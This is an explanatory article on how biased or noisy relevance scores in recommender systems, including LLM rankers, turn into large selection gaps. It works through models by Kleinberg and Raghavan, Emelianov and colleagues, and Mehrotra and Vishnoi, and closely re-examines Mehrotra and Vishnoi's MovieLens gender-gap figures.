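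These examples were selected, and often use a single ad. Wording also had a large effect on the scores. For example, Qwen-7B gave the engineering job a relevance score of 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to ...". Real searches also rarely mention gender or race.

Gan and Dong (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* and found much smaller effects. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B a user's film or music history and added one sentence about the user's age, gender or both. This sentence changed the recommendations by 0.52 to 0.64, on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (no overlap). Just rewording the request changed them by 0.45 to 0.61. In every setting, the identity sentence had the larger effect, by 0.03 to 0.08, and moved the list towards items popular with the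 user's group.

### Unequal selection from content alone

A model can favour one group's items without any information about the group, if it favours content that the group produces more often. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested this with 10,000 posts from Twitter/X. The 1,000 people who wrote the posts had reported their age, gender, race and other details in a survey. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose 10 posts from sets of 100, in some conditions using only the text.

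When the instruction was simply to rank the posts, the share about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among the rest. The models also tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. These preferences affected whose posts appeared. On average across models and instructions, authors aged 65 and over gained 3.5 percentage points and those aged 25 to 34 lost 2.7. Left-leaning authors gained 3.8 points and right-leaning authors 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9. Black authors lost 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o mini slightly favoured women.

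Differences in subject matter may explain the age gap. News and social issues made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. When the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the significant demographic effects shrank by a median of 33%, and about a third of them lost significance. The disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only with Claude. The remaining effects may come from language features that the researchers did not measure.

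Telling the models who wrote each post changed little once they had the text and the numbers of likes, reposts and followers. Those numbers generally widened the gaps. Men gained 11.5 points when the models had to find controversial posts, but the gender gap almost disappeared when they had to find popular or engaging ones.

The study shows that posts were selected unequally, but it does not show that the models scored any group's posts too low. It did not measure how much readers would have liked the posts left out, and some readers may well want news.

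*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) found that reordering search results with language models neither improved nor worsened the balance of groups in them. The researchers had three reasoning models (Rank1, ReasonRank and Qwen3-Reranker) and three other models (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA) reorder Wikipedia articles. They compared each group's exposure in the top ten with a target based on the relevant articles and the world's population. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, every list scored between 0.33 and 0.36, before and after reordering.

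The measure may be too insensitive to detect much. It combines eight attributes, from gender to the age of the article, and it barely differed even between a poor keyword search and a nearly perfect ranking. The researchers treated lists as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 0.05, but no two of their lists differed by even half that much. When they scored attributes separately, the region an article was about scored lowest with every model. They suggest that the text often fails to mention the region, so a model that judges only the text cannot balance the list by region.

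## How a small score gap becomes a large selection gap

If a recommender scores one group's films 10% too low, the group can lose far more than 10% of its places on the list. It may lose half or all of them, because a film just below the cut-off gets no place. The loss depends on the size of the error, the length of the list and how close the best films' scores are to each other.

### The bias factor

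Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out the basic model for hiring. A committee wants to interview the k best applicants from two groups, and true potential follows the same distribution in both. The committee judges one group correctly. It divides every potential in the other group by a number greater than 1, then picks the k highest results. Later work usually multiplies by a number below 1 instead, which comes to the same thing:

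observed score = β × true value

With a β of 0.8, a film with a true value of 0.9 scores 0.72. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's notation, the same bias would be 1.25.

They chose a constant factor partly because it roughly fits studies in which evaluators marked down women and minority candidates with a given level of achievement. They assume that the groups are equally good because, in many settings, any real difference seems small compared with the effect of bias, and because equal groups are the natural case to understand first. If the groups did differ, some of the gap in selection would reflect real differences in quality.

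Mehrotra and Vishnoi's model allows any increasing function in place of the constant factor. Their example is a rating campaign like the one against the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*, with its all-female cast. Suppose a tenth of users give every women-led film the lowest mark, 1, whatever they think of it. A film that deserves an average of v then gets 0.9v + 0.1. One that deserves 5 gets 4.6 and one that deserves 2 gets 1.9, so the best films lose the most.

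Because the order within each group stays correct, a system that values a list by the sum of its items' values still picks the best films from each group. The only error is in how many it takes from each. One extension of the model lets the function vary by category, so a group's scores could be too low for "war" and correct for "drama". Another extension covers overlapping groups by applying one function after the other. A film that belongs to two groups, each with a β of 0.9, gets a score of 0.81 times its true value.

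### One thousand films

Suppose a catalogue has 500 men-led and 500 women-led films, and true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Without bias, the top 100 would contain the best 50 films from each group, all with true values above 0.9.

Now let β be 0.9 for the women-led films, so that their observed scores run from 0 to 0.9. Call the observed score of the last film on the list t. The number of men-led films above this cut-off is 500 × (1 − t). A women-led film reaches it only if its true value is at least t/β, so the number of those is 500 × (1 − t/β). Together they must fill the k places:

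500 × (1 − t) + 500 × (1 − t/β) = k

which gives

t = (2 − k/500) / (1 + 1/β)

For a list of 100, t is 1.8 / 2.111, or 0.853. About 74 men-led films score higher than that. A women-led film needs a true value of at least 0.853 / 0.9, or 0.947, and only about 26 reach it. The other 24 women-led films that belong on the list, with true values between 0.900 and 0.947, lose their places to men-led films with true values between 0.853 and 0.900.

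With a β of 0.8, the cut-off is 1.8 / 2.25 = 0.8. No women-led film can score higher than 0.8, so all 100 films on the list are men-led.

The same error has a much smaller effect on a long list. With a β of 0.9 and 500 places, the cut-off score is 1 / 2.111 = 0.474, so women-led films need a true value of 0.526 to be selected. They get about 237 of the places, and the other films get about 263.

| β | Places (k) | Cut-off | Men-led | Women-led | Mean true value | Mean without bias |
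|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.474 | 263 | 237 | 0.749 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.853 | 74 | 26 | 0.939 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.900 | 50 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.980 | 10 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 0.444 | 278 | 222 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.800 | 100 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

In the list of 500, most of the women-led films are so far above the cut-off that they stay on it even after losing 10% of their score. In a short list, the films competing for a place differ in true value by less than the 10% error. The bias therefore excludes a larger share of women-led films as the list gets shorter relative to the catalogue.

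The list has no women-led films once enough men-led films have values above β to fill it, which happens when 500 × (1 − β) is at least k. A β of 0.9 is low enough for a list of 50, and 0.98 is low enough for a list of 10. Enlarging the catalogue has the same effect as shortening the list. With 1,000 films in each group and a β of 0.9, the top 100 would have no women-led films. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if true values have a maximum and bias keeps one group's scores below it, the chance that the group gets any of a fixed number of places falls to zero as the pool grows.

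The Netflix block holds 25 titles from a catalogue of about 7,000. If that catalogue were like the one in the example, with half the titles in each group and evenly spread values, a β of 0.993 would be enough to exclude one group from the block. Real catalogues are less regular, and each subscriber gets a different list, but an error far too small to notice in the scores could still affect which titles are selected.

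*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from a model in which selection is fair, but one group expects less benefit from being selected and therefore makes less effort. The paper uses the "80% rule", an American guideline that treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. When the groups are equal in size and 1 candidate in 10 succeeds, the factor has to be at least 0.976 to meet this rule. With a factor of 0.8, at least half of all candidates have to succeed, as in the table's split of 278 to 222.

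Users lose less than film-makers do. At a β of 0.8, the mean true value of the top 100 falls from 0.95 to 0.90, or about 5%, and at 0.9 it falls by about 1%. The users' loss does not keep growing as the list gets shorter. With a β of 0.9, it peaks at 2.6% for a list of 50, where the last women-led film drops out, and is only 0.5% for a list of 10. Users of the shortest list lose little because the catalogue has ten excellent men-led films, but equally good women-led films have no chance of appearing on that list.

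Selecting in two stages can prevent much of this if the second stage has more accurate scores. Suppose a rough ranking with a β of 0.9 picks 500 films, and an unbiased model then picks the best 100 of those. Among women-led films, the rough ranking removes only those with true values below 0.526, so the 50 best survive and the final list is evenly split. Celis and colleagues similarly suggest that institutions could pre-select a larger group and then apply a different selection process to it. If both stages use the same biased scores, the result is the same as picking 100 films at once.

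In the list of 100 with a β of 0.9, the women-led films have a higher average true value than the men-led ones, 0.974 compared with 0.926, because they needed a higher true value to be selected. But Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a stronger bias can lower the average value of the films that overcome it. Suppose one film from each group competes for a single place, and each film is worth 1, 5, 9 or 13 with equal probability. If the women-led film wins only when it is worth more than twice as much as its rival, the winners from that group are worth 10 on average. If it has to be worth more than three times as much, they are worth 9 on average, because a film worth 13 can no longer beat one worth 5.

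### When a few films are far better than the rest

The example depends on the true values being bunched together at the top. Kleinberg and Raghavan mostly study the opposite case, a power law, in which a few candidates are worth many times as much as the rest. The smallest value is 1, and the probability of a higher one falls according to a fixed power:

P(true value ≥ t) = 1 / t^(1+δ)

If δ is 1, for instance, one film in 100 is worth at least 10. With a β of 0.8, a women-led film needs a true value of t/0.8 to reach an observed score of t, which has a probability of 0.64 / t². If each group has 500 films, about 64 women-led films therefore score above the cut-off for every 100 men-led ones, wherever the cut-off is. Both the top 100 and the top 500 would be about 61% men-led. The average true value of either list would be only 0.6% lower than without bias, because the gaps between the best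 films are so large that a 20% error seldom changes their order.

A shorter list therefore does not always exclude more of the group. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that power laws fit citations, downloads and sales fairly well, so a score based on popularity could behave this way. Relevance scores and star ratings have a maximum, which makes them more like the first example. But a relevance score can resemble a power law over much of its range if most films score close to zero and a few score far higher, as is common for tags.

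The power-law model can also estimate β from past choices. Suppose women-led films came first in 39 of 100 lists, each drawn from equal numbers of men-led and women-led films. With a δ of 1, the most likely β is the square root of 39/61, or 0.80. This estimate depends on the groups being equally good. If men-led films were better, the same calculation would wrongly count the difference in quality as bias.

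### Scores that are noisier but not lower

A group's selection can also go wrong when its scores are correct on average. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study scores that differ between groups only in their precision:

observed score = true value + random error

The error averages zero in both groups but varies more in one. For example, an employer might have less experience judging one group's applicants. In a recommender, the noisier group could be films with few reviews or clicks.

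Suppose the true values in two groups of 500 films follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The system scores one group exactly, but the other group's scores contain random errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. The 100 highest-scoring films will include about 69 from the group with errors and 31 from the other. Many of the 69 are there because random errors raised their scores, so their true values average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the other 31.

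When one group's scores are noisier, the direction of the gap depends on the length of the list. Emelianov and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the difference in noise selects too many of the noisier group when it selects fewer than half of all candidates. When it selects more than half, it selects too few of that group, because unlucky errors push good candidates below the cut-off. At exactly half, it selects both groups at the same rate. In the 1,000-film example, by contrast, a β below 1 never gives the affected group more than its share, whatever the length of the list.

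In the example, a system that accounted for the noise would move each noisy score halfway towards the average. This would reverse the split, with about 31 films from the noisier group and 69 from the other. That is the best list the system could make from its information, but it still under-represents films that are just as good as the rest. A gap in selection can therefore arise because the system has too little evidence about a group, even if it doesn't tend to score that group too low.

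The two kinds of error can also occur together. If films about women had fewer reviews, their scores might be too low and too noisy, and in a short list the noise would hide part of the bias. The effect of noise can be large. Emelianov and colleagues compared ignoring the noise with selecting the same proportion of each group, and found that quality generally differed most when the selection was small.

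### Lists that reward variety

So far the value of a list has been the sum of its films' values, but a tenth thriller usually adds less to a list than the first. Many systems therefore use a diminishing-returns objective. In the family of objectives that Mehrotra and Vishnoi study, the system adds up the selected items' scores in each category, applies a function that flattens as the total rises, and adds the results:

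F(S) = Σ over categories g(sum of the scores of the selected items in the category)

Here S is the list, and g could be a square root. If every thriller has a score of 1, the first adds 1 to the list's value, the second adds √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 and the third adds about 0.32. The function is submodular, meaning that an item adds at least as much value to a list as it would to a longer list that contains all the same items.

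Biased scores can make such a system give too many places to one category. Suppose a list has five places, the candidates are men-led thrillers and women-led comedies, and every film has a true value of 1. The best list has three films of one kind and two of the other, with a value of √3 + √2 = 3.15. Now let β be 0.25 for the comedies, a severe bias that keeps the numbers simple. This is how much each further film appears to add:

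| Film in its category | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The system takes the five largest numbers, which belong to four thrillers and one comedy. The true value of this list is √4 + √1 = 3.00, about 5% less than that of the best list. Viewers get less variety than the formula was supposed to provide, even though every film on the list is as good as any other.

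The square root still limits the imbalance, since a system that added up the scores would have chosen five thrillers. With a milder β of 0.9 and 100 places, the square root would give about 53 places to thrillers and 47 to comedies, while adding up the scores would give all 100 to thrillers.

The version that Nassif, Cansizlar and colleagues (2018), in *Diversifying Music Recommendations*, tested for Amazon Music's mobile app uses a logarithm. Amazon gives each item a personalised score, and the value of a list, in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's notation, is

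F(S) = Σ over genres log(1 + sum of the scores of the selected songs in the genre)

How well this protects a genre depends on the size of the scores. Suppose every song deserves a score of 1,000, but one genre has a β of 0.25, so its songs score 250. The first song in that genre appears to add 5.5 instead of 6.9, but the second adds 0.69 with or without the bias. The logarithm turns a constant factor into a constant difference, so the bias has almost no effect after the first song. If the songs deserve a score of 1 and get 0.25, this protection largely disappears, and the unbiased genre again gets four of the five places.

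No such formula prevents bias within a category. If a genre has songs from both groups, the system will still choose weaker songs from the favoured group over better ones from the other.

Spotify's version has a different weakness. Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *Mostra*, describe a system that puts tracks in order for radio-like listening sessions. As well as predicting whether the user will finish a track, it considers whether the artist is new to the user, whether the artist is emerging and whether Spotify wants to promote the track. Mehrotra and Vishnoi summarise the value of the resulting playlist as

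F(S) = sum of relevance scores + Σ over the other goals √(number of tracks that meet the goal)

Three tracks that meet the same goal add √3 ≈ 1.73, while two that meet one goal and one that meets another add √2 + √1 ≈ 2.41. No square root is applied to the relevance scores, so a bias in them has its full effect.

The system also applies a stricter rule before it considers the other goals. At each step, it finds the most relevant track left and excludes any track whose predicted relevance is lower by a set tolerance or more. The researchers tested tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%. Suppose two tracks are equally relevant, but one belongs to a group with a β of 0.9. Its score is 10% lower, so it is excluded under all three settings, even if it is by an emerging artist and new to the user. The track can return at a later step, when the best remaining score is lower, so the rule mainly keeps the group's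 tracks out of the early places.

A wider tolerance would let more of these tracks through, but it has a price. When the researchers raised it from 1% to 10%, their measure of user satisfaction for the first five tracks fell from 69.6 to 66.3 out of 100. These were offline tests on listening records. Rishabh Mehrotra, in *Multi-objective diversification via Submodular Counterfactual Scoring for Track Sequencing on Spotify*, describes a large live test of the same approach. (This is the *Mostra* co-author, not the Mehrotra of the bias model.)

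### Losses in simulated playlists

Mehrotra and Vishnoi measured how much biased scores reduced the value of the selected songs in two simulations based on the Spotify and Amazon formulas. In each, a system chose 50 songs from 250. They divided the songs into two groups at random, so neither group was better on average, and multiplied the second group's scores by a factor β between 0 and 1. The unbiased group made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the songs. The system added songs one at a time, always choosing the one that seemed to add the most value, with no quota or other correction.

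In the Spotify simulation, the main score was a song's popularity, which followed a power law. Four fifths of the songs were by emerging artists, none of whom had a big hit, and about nine tenths of the songs were new to the user. The bias affected only popularity, since a platform knows which artists are emerging and what a user has played. In the Amazon simulation, each song belonged to one of three genres, and its score was its number of plays, which also followed a power law.

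The paper gives several figures for the largest loss. Its introduction mentions 12% and the caption of its main chart 15%, but the worst cases are in the appendix, which covers all the group sizes. In those cases, the system lost up to 15% of the best possible value in the Spotify simulation and up to 25% in the Amazon one, both when β was below 0.1 and only a quarter of the songs were in the unbiased group.

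That quarter is about 62 songs. A system that scores everything else close to zero will fill most of its 50 places from these 62, including many mediocre ones. Similarly, in the 1,000-film example, if β were close to zero, a list of 500 would contain every men-led film, and its mean true value would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. The mean for a list of 100 would fall by only 5%, because there are enough good men-led films to fill it. Extreme bias therefore harms users most when the favoured group is small compared with the list.

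These are worst cases, since a β below 0.1 means a group's scores are less than a tenth of what they should be. The loss shrank towards zero as β approached 1. In the Amazon simulation, the groups were spread at random across the genres, so the loss probably came mostly from choosing the wrong songs within each genre, which the logarithm does not prevent.

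## The MovieLens case: a threefold gap in scores, six percent in ratings

Mehrotra and Vishnoi studied real films as well as simulated playlists, and their film results are the best-documented example of a large gap in relevance scores alongside nearly even ratings. In several MovieLens genres, films led by men had around three times the average relevance score of other films, while average ratings differed by about 6% at most. It is not clear that the gap in scores shows bias, because women lead fewer action films and westerns than men do, and that alone could produce most of it.

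The films come from MovieLens 20M, a public data set of 20,000,263 ratings of 27,278 films, made by 138,493 users between January 1995 and March 2015 (GroupLens, *ml 20m README*, 2016). Every user had rated at least 20 films, so they are more interested in films than most people. The data set does not include users' age or gender, so it cannot be used to compare how men and women rated the films.

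Only about two in five films have relevance scores. GroupLens (2015) reports 12 million scores for 1,100 tags, which works out to roughly 11,000 films. The scores are for tags, not genres. MovieLens genres are labels that a film either has or lacks, so a film's relevance to the action genre presumably means its predicted score for the tag "action".

### Sorting films by their lead

The download doesn't include actors, so Mehrotra and Vishnoi added them. They treated the first-listed actor as the lead, guessed that person's gender from the name, and kept only films where the guess had a confidence of at least 0.9. This left 6,612 films led by men and 1,990 led by others. Nearly all the others are probably women, since a name doesn't indicate whether someone is nonbinary.

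The second group makes up 23% of the films, which is plausible for a catalogue that ends in 2015. *Gender Representation in the Film Industry*, an analysis on the data blog Stat Significant, puts women's share of starring roles at roughly 20% until the early 1990s and 40% by 2020. Women's share was lower among the biggest hits for much of that time. *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World* (Lauzen, 2026) reports that women were the protagonists of 16% of the top-grossing American films in 2002 and 11% in 2011.

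The first-listed actor is not always the lead. In GroupLens' film data, the cast of *Toy Story* begins with Tim Allen, who voices Buzz Lightyear, rather than Tom Hanks, who voices the main character, Woody. Both are men, so the error doesn't affect the result, but it could in a film with a male and a female star, where the order of the names may depend on fame or a contract. Lauzen's researchers watch each film and decide whose perspective the story is told from. By that standard, 53% of the top films of 2025 had a male protagonist, 29% a female one, and 18% an ensemble or a mixture. The first-listed rule has no category for ensembles, so it counts each of those films as male-led or female-led.

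The confidence threshold also affected the two groups differently, removing about 10% of Mehrotra and Vishnoi's 7,382 films led by men but about 23% of their 2,572 films led by others. If ambiguous names are more common in some countries than in others, the threshold may also have changed the mix of countries in each group.

Wrong guesses would tend to make the gap look smaller. If the method mistook 2% of the 6,612 men for women, about 130 men-led films would end up in a group of roughly 2,000, and their scores would pull the two averages closer together. When the researchers dropped the threshold, the gap for action films narrowed, and the gap for adventure films went from just over twofold to just under. More wrong guesses could explain this, but so could the extra films themselves.

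Better information on gender is available. *Long-term patterns of gender imbalance in an industry*, a study of American film-making over a century, took the recorded gender of more than 1.8 million people from IMDb. The film-industry researcher Stephen Follows identifies gender from databases that list actors and actresses separately and from the pronouns in people's biographies. MovieLens 20M includes each film's IMDb number, so anyone repeating the MovieLens study could replace the guessed genders with recorded ones.

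### Scores and ratings by genre

These are three of the average relevance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Genre | Led by men | Led by others | Men's average ÷ others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.0604 | 0.0213 | 2.8 |
| Western | 0.0093 | 0.0027 | 3.4 |
| Romance | 0.0306 | 0.0689 | 0.44 |

For action, the average rating was 3.11 stars for men-led films and 3.04 for the others, a difference of about 2%. Users seem to have enjoyed the two groups almost equally, although one had nearly three times the relevance score.

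In romance, horror and musicals, the gap favours films not led by men. In romance, their average score was more than twice that of men-led films. Any bias against women-led films would therefore have to depend on the genre, which one version of the model allows.

Comparing the two gaps as ratios makes the contrast look larger than it is. Relevance scores start at 0 and most are very low, so a small difference can produce a large ratio. Star ratings start at 0.5 and their averages are close to 3, so a threefold gap is practically impossible. As a share of the scale, the gap for action movies is 3.9% in relevance and 1.6% in ratings. For westerns, which have the largest ratio in the table, the relevance gap is 0.0066, less than 1% of the scale.

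Neither comparison reveals much about selection, since two groups could have very different averages and equally good candidates at the top, or the reverse.

### Which films are in the averages?

According to the table's caption, each average covers the films within a genre. If so, men-led action films have an average score of 0.06 for "action", which is hard to believe because a score of 0 means that the tag is irrelevant to the film.

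A film's scores for unrelated tags make a useful comparison. In the few raw MovieLens 20M scores shown in the documentation for some code hosted on Code Climate, *Toy Story* has 0.078 for "zombie", 0.036 for "wwii" and 0.025 for "007". If the caption is right, *Toy Story* scores higher for "zombie" than men-led action films score on average for action. The average for men-led westerns, 0.0093, is lower than any of the *Toy Story* scores shown.

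The caption may be wrong, as at least one other in the paper is. The table of averages without the confidence threshold has a caption about ratings, but its numbers are relevance scores.

A plain average over all the films in each group does not fit well either. GroupLens notes that many films have scores close to zero, but not exactly zero, for unrelated tags. If a typical unrelated film scores 0.02 or more for "western", the average over thousands of films could not be as low as 0.0093.

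The numbers make sense if the researchers averaged over each whole group and counted a film as zero for any genre it did not belong to. Suppose action films average 0.5 for "action", whoever leads them. If 12% of men-led films are action films, the average for the men-led group is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. If 4.3% of the other films are action films, their average is about 0.021. These are almost exactly the published figures, and they would arise even if the algorithm scored men's and women's action films the same.

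Averaging over the whole catalogue would also explain why the western averages are so low. Westerns are much rarer than action films, so they would add little to such an average. Within a genre, a western should score at least as high for "western" as an action film does for "action", because westerns are easy to recognise. Yet the average for men-led westerns is less than a sixth of that for men-led action films. The researchers might have rescaled all the scores to make them smaller, but a single rescaling would not change the ratios between groups, so it could not produce this difference between genres.

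If this reading is correct, the published averages can be used to estimate how many films of each genre have a lead who is not a man. Multiplying a group's average by its number of films gives the total score of its films in that genre. If the films score equally well in both groups, these totals are proportional to the numbers of films. For action:

share led by others = (1,990 × 0.0213) / (1,990 × 0.0213 + 6,612 × 0.0604) = 0.096

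So the gap for action would disappear if women led 9.6% of action films. The same calculation gives 8% for westerns and 40% for romance.

These shares are close to those in other data. Stat Significant found that women headline 11% of action films and 50% of romances, counting whoever is first on the call sheet (the daily schedule for cast and crew), which is similar to the first-listed rule. The evidence for westerns is weaker. *Beyond the spotlight*, a study of film reviews, found no westerns with a woman as first actor, but it also found women first in 80% of thrillers, so its sample may be unusual.

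The genres where the gap reverses also fit the pattern. *Measuring Female Representation and Impact in Films over Time* (2020) identifies horror and romance as genres whose casts favour women, although often in stereotypical parts. *Using Data Science to Understand the Film Industry's Gender Gap* (2019), which analysed film subtitles, found the most interaction among women in romance and the least in war films. Men's and women's roles were most alike in musicals.

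Sorting films by their lead probably makes such differences larger. TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women* reports that women had 30.4% of speaking roles in action and adventure films and 38.7% in comedies, a much narrower range than Stat Significant's 11% to 50% for leads, although the two sources cover different years and genres. Grouping films by their whole cast might therefore give the groups a more similar mix of genres and smaller gaps in average score.

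None of this rules out bias. A stereotype would also raise the scores of men-led films for "action" and of women-led films for "romance", so the reversal is compatible with both explanations, and both could be true. If women led 11% of the action films in the study, as in Stat Significant's data, the mix of genres alone would produce a ratio of 2.4. The published ratio of 2.8 would then require women-led action films to score about 14% lower than men-led ones. An error of that size could keep many women-led action films off a short list.

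But the estimate is too sensitive to the make-up of the catalogue to support this conclusion. If women led 9% of the action films instead of 11%, the mix of genres alone would produce a ratio of 3.0. Women-led action films would then have to score about 7% higher than men-led ones to bring the ratio down to 2.8, so the apparent bias would be reversed.

If the action gap came from a bias that multiplied the true scores of all films led by women by the same factor, that factor would be 0.0213 / 0.0604, or 0.35. True scores can't exceed 1, so none of these films could score above 0.35 for "action". Checking a few well-known films, such as *Kill Bill* or *Aliens*, would probably be enough to reject this explanation. A smaller or less regular bias would be harder to detect.

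The published rating gap varies by genre, so the researchers must have calculated ratings genre by genre. An average over all of a group's films would give the same gap for every genre. If they calculated the relevance scores over each whole group, the threefold gap and the 6% gap come from different sets of films, and the contrast between them is not evidence of bias.

To find the cause of the gap, someone would need to compare "action" scores by group among only the films that MovieLens labels as action films. *Long-term patterns of gender imbalance in an industry* used the same kind of check, examining each genre separately to find out whether changes in the popularity of genres explained the fall in women's share of film casts between 1922 and 1950. For MovieLens, all the necessary data are public, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi's paper links to their code, which should show how they calculated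 the averages. No later study appears to have re-examined the averages, so the cause of the gap remains an open question.

Even a gap within the genre might not reflect bias. Follows found that the average film in his data had just over 2.5 genres on IMDb. If women-led action films are more often also romances or comedies, they may contain less action, in which case a lower "action" score would be correct.

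### Lists chosen from the scores

Mehrotra and Vishnoi also tested whether correcting for the gap would produce better lists. They took the five genres, including action, adventure and western, in which men-led films had at least twice the average score of other films. They then tried all 31 combinations of one or more of these genres, with lists of 50 to 200 films.

For each combination, a system selected films by their relevance scores. The researchers compared its lists with those from their own method, which adjusts the balance between the groups. They judged each list by the average user rating of its films, which they used as a stand-in for latent utility.

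The results were modest. Their method improved the average rating by 3% or more in 14 combinations, changed it by less than 1% in 13, and lowered it by up to 2% in the other 4. Average ratings were about three stars, so a 3% gain is roughly a tenth of a star.

The 31 combinations also provide less evidence than 31 separate tests would. Each genre belongs to 16 of them, so one genre where the method worked well could account for all 14 gains. The researchers chose genres with a large gap in favour of men, so the experiment does not show what the method would do in romance or horror, where men-led films have lower scores.

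The model predicts only small gains from correcting bias, so small gains are not evidence against bias. Suppose true values were spread evenly in both groups, and bias kept all 1,990 films not led by men off a list of 200. The list's average value would fall by less than 0.4%, because the best 200 of the 6,612 men-led films are nearly as good as the best 200 of all 8,602. A perfect correction could do no more than recover that loss.

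By this standard, gains of 3% are surprisingly large. The most likely reason is that a film's relevance to a genre is a poor guide to its rating. Under the model's assumptions, relevance scores rank the films within each group by true value. If ratings represent true value, this no longer holds, because a film can be highly relevant to action and still be rated poorly. Replacing some films with others can then raise or lower the average rating for reasons unrelated to bias. For action, the group that the method is meant to help even has slightly lower ratings on average, so any gain has to come from the particular films the method adds.

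Ratings also don't measure whether a list matches what the user asked for. A user might ask for ten westerns and get ten with an average rating of 3.0. Replacing a western rated 3.0 with a romantic drama rated 3.6 raises the average to 3.06, a gain of 2%. The list then does better on the experiment's measure, even though it contains only nine of the ten westerns the user wanted.

Whether this happened depends on how many suitable films each group had. If the averages cover each whole group, and westerns typically score 0.5 for "western", the data contain about 123 men-led westerns and only 11 other westerns. A correction that gave the second group 23% of a 100-film list of westerns would require 23 films from that group, so at least 12 of them would not be westerns, though they could still have excellent ratings.

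If the averages cover only films within a genre, there may be plenty of good candidates, and the gains could come from films that the scores had wrongly excluded. The experiment would separate these cases better if it counted a film's rating only when the film belonged to a requested genre.

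## Why user ratings can stay even

The small rating gap in MovieLens, at most about 6%, would be unsurprising whether or not the relevance scores were biased.

### Enjoyment and genre fit

Viewers never see a film's relevance score, so they do not judge the film by it. Suppose a system gives a film about army nurses a score of 0.3 for "war" when it deserves 0.6. The error can change which people watch the film and how many, but those who do watch it will enjoy it as much as they would have if the score had been right.

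Ratings could also stay even if the film had few battles and 0.3 were its correct score, because its audience could still love it. The ratings therefore do not show whether the score is biased or accurate.

### People rate what they choose

Most people watch films they expect to like, so an average rating leaves out many of those who would have disliked the film. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured this effect in music. In 2006, they asked users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, and provided a 30-second clip of each. They then compared the answers of 5,400 people with the ratings the same people had already given songs from the set during normal use.

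Ratings of 4 and 5 were much less common for the random songs. The difference came from which songs the participants rated, not from stricter rating, because when they had already rated a random song, the two ratings usually matched. LaunchCast contributed to this difference because it used people's ratings to choose what to play them, as a film recommender does.

About 94% of participants said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Dislike therefore did not stop most people from rating a song they had heard. The missing low ratings were probably mainly for songs they never heard.

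This kind of self-selection can hide a real difference in appeal. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 400 would give film A four stars and the rest would give it two, for an average of 2.8. Only 100 would give film B four stars and the rest would give it two, for an average of 2.2. If 90% of the people who would like a film watch and rate it, but only 1% of the others do, A gets 360 fours and six twos, and B gets 90 fours and nine twos. Their published averages are 3.97 and 3.82, so the gap shrinks from 0.6 stars to 0.15.

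A biased list can add to this effect. If people can find a film only by searching for its name, most of its viewers will have been keen to see it. Its average rating may then be higher than if the system had recommended it widely.

A film's average rating is still right if the chance that someone rates it depends only on the film. If that chance also depends on the rating the person would give, the averages are wrong, by amounts that can differ between films. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, call this dependence on both film and rating multifactorial bias. They correct for it by dividing each rating's weight by the probability that the person would have given it. For film A, 360 fours divided by 0.9 makes 400, and six twos divided by 0.01 makes 600, which restores the true average of 2.8.

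They tested the correction on the LaunchCast data by training a model on the self-chosen ratings and predicting the ratings of random songs. These are the mean squared errors:

| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.83 |
| For the song only | 1.94 |
| For the mark only | 0.99 |
| For both | 0.96 |

Nearly all the improvement came from correcting for the rating value, so the high values among self-chosen ratings had distorted the model's predictions far more than the popularity of some songs had. In Coat, a smaller data set, correcting for popularity as well made more of a difference, reducing the error from 1.17 to 1.10.

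To estimate the probabilities, the researchers needed some ratings of randomly chosen items, about 2,700 for LaunchCast. The MovieLens users picked their own films, so correcting the ratings of men-led and women-led films this way would require collecting new data.

### High marks and popular films

Marlin and colleagues found that ratings on MovieLens and Netflix also contained a much larger share of high scores than the ratings in their random sample of songs. When most ratings are near the top of the scale, group averages look alike. Suppose one group's ratings are 20% threes, 50% fours and 30% fives, for an average of 4.1. A second group with 20% threes, 65% fours and 15% fives has an average of 3.95. The first group has twice the share of fives, but the averages differ by less than 4%.

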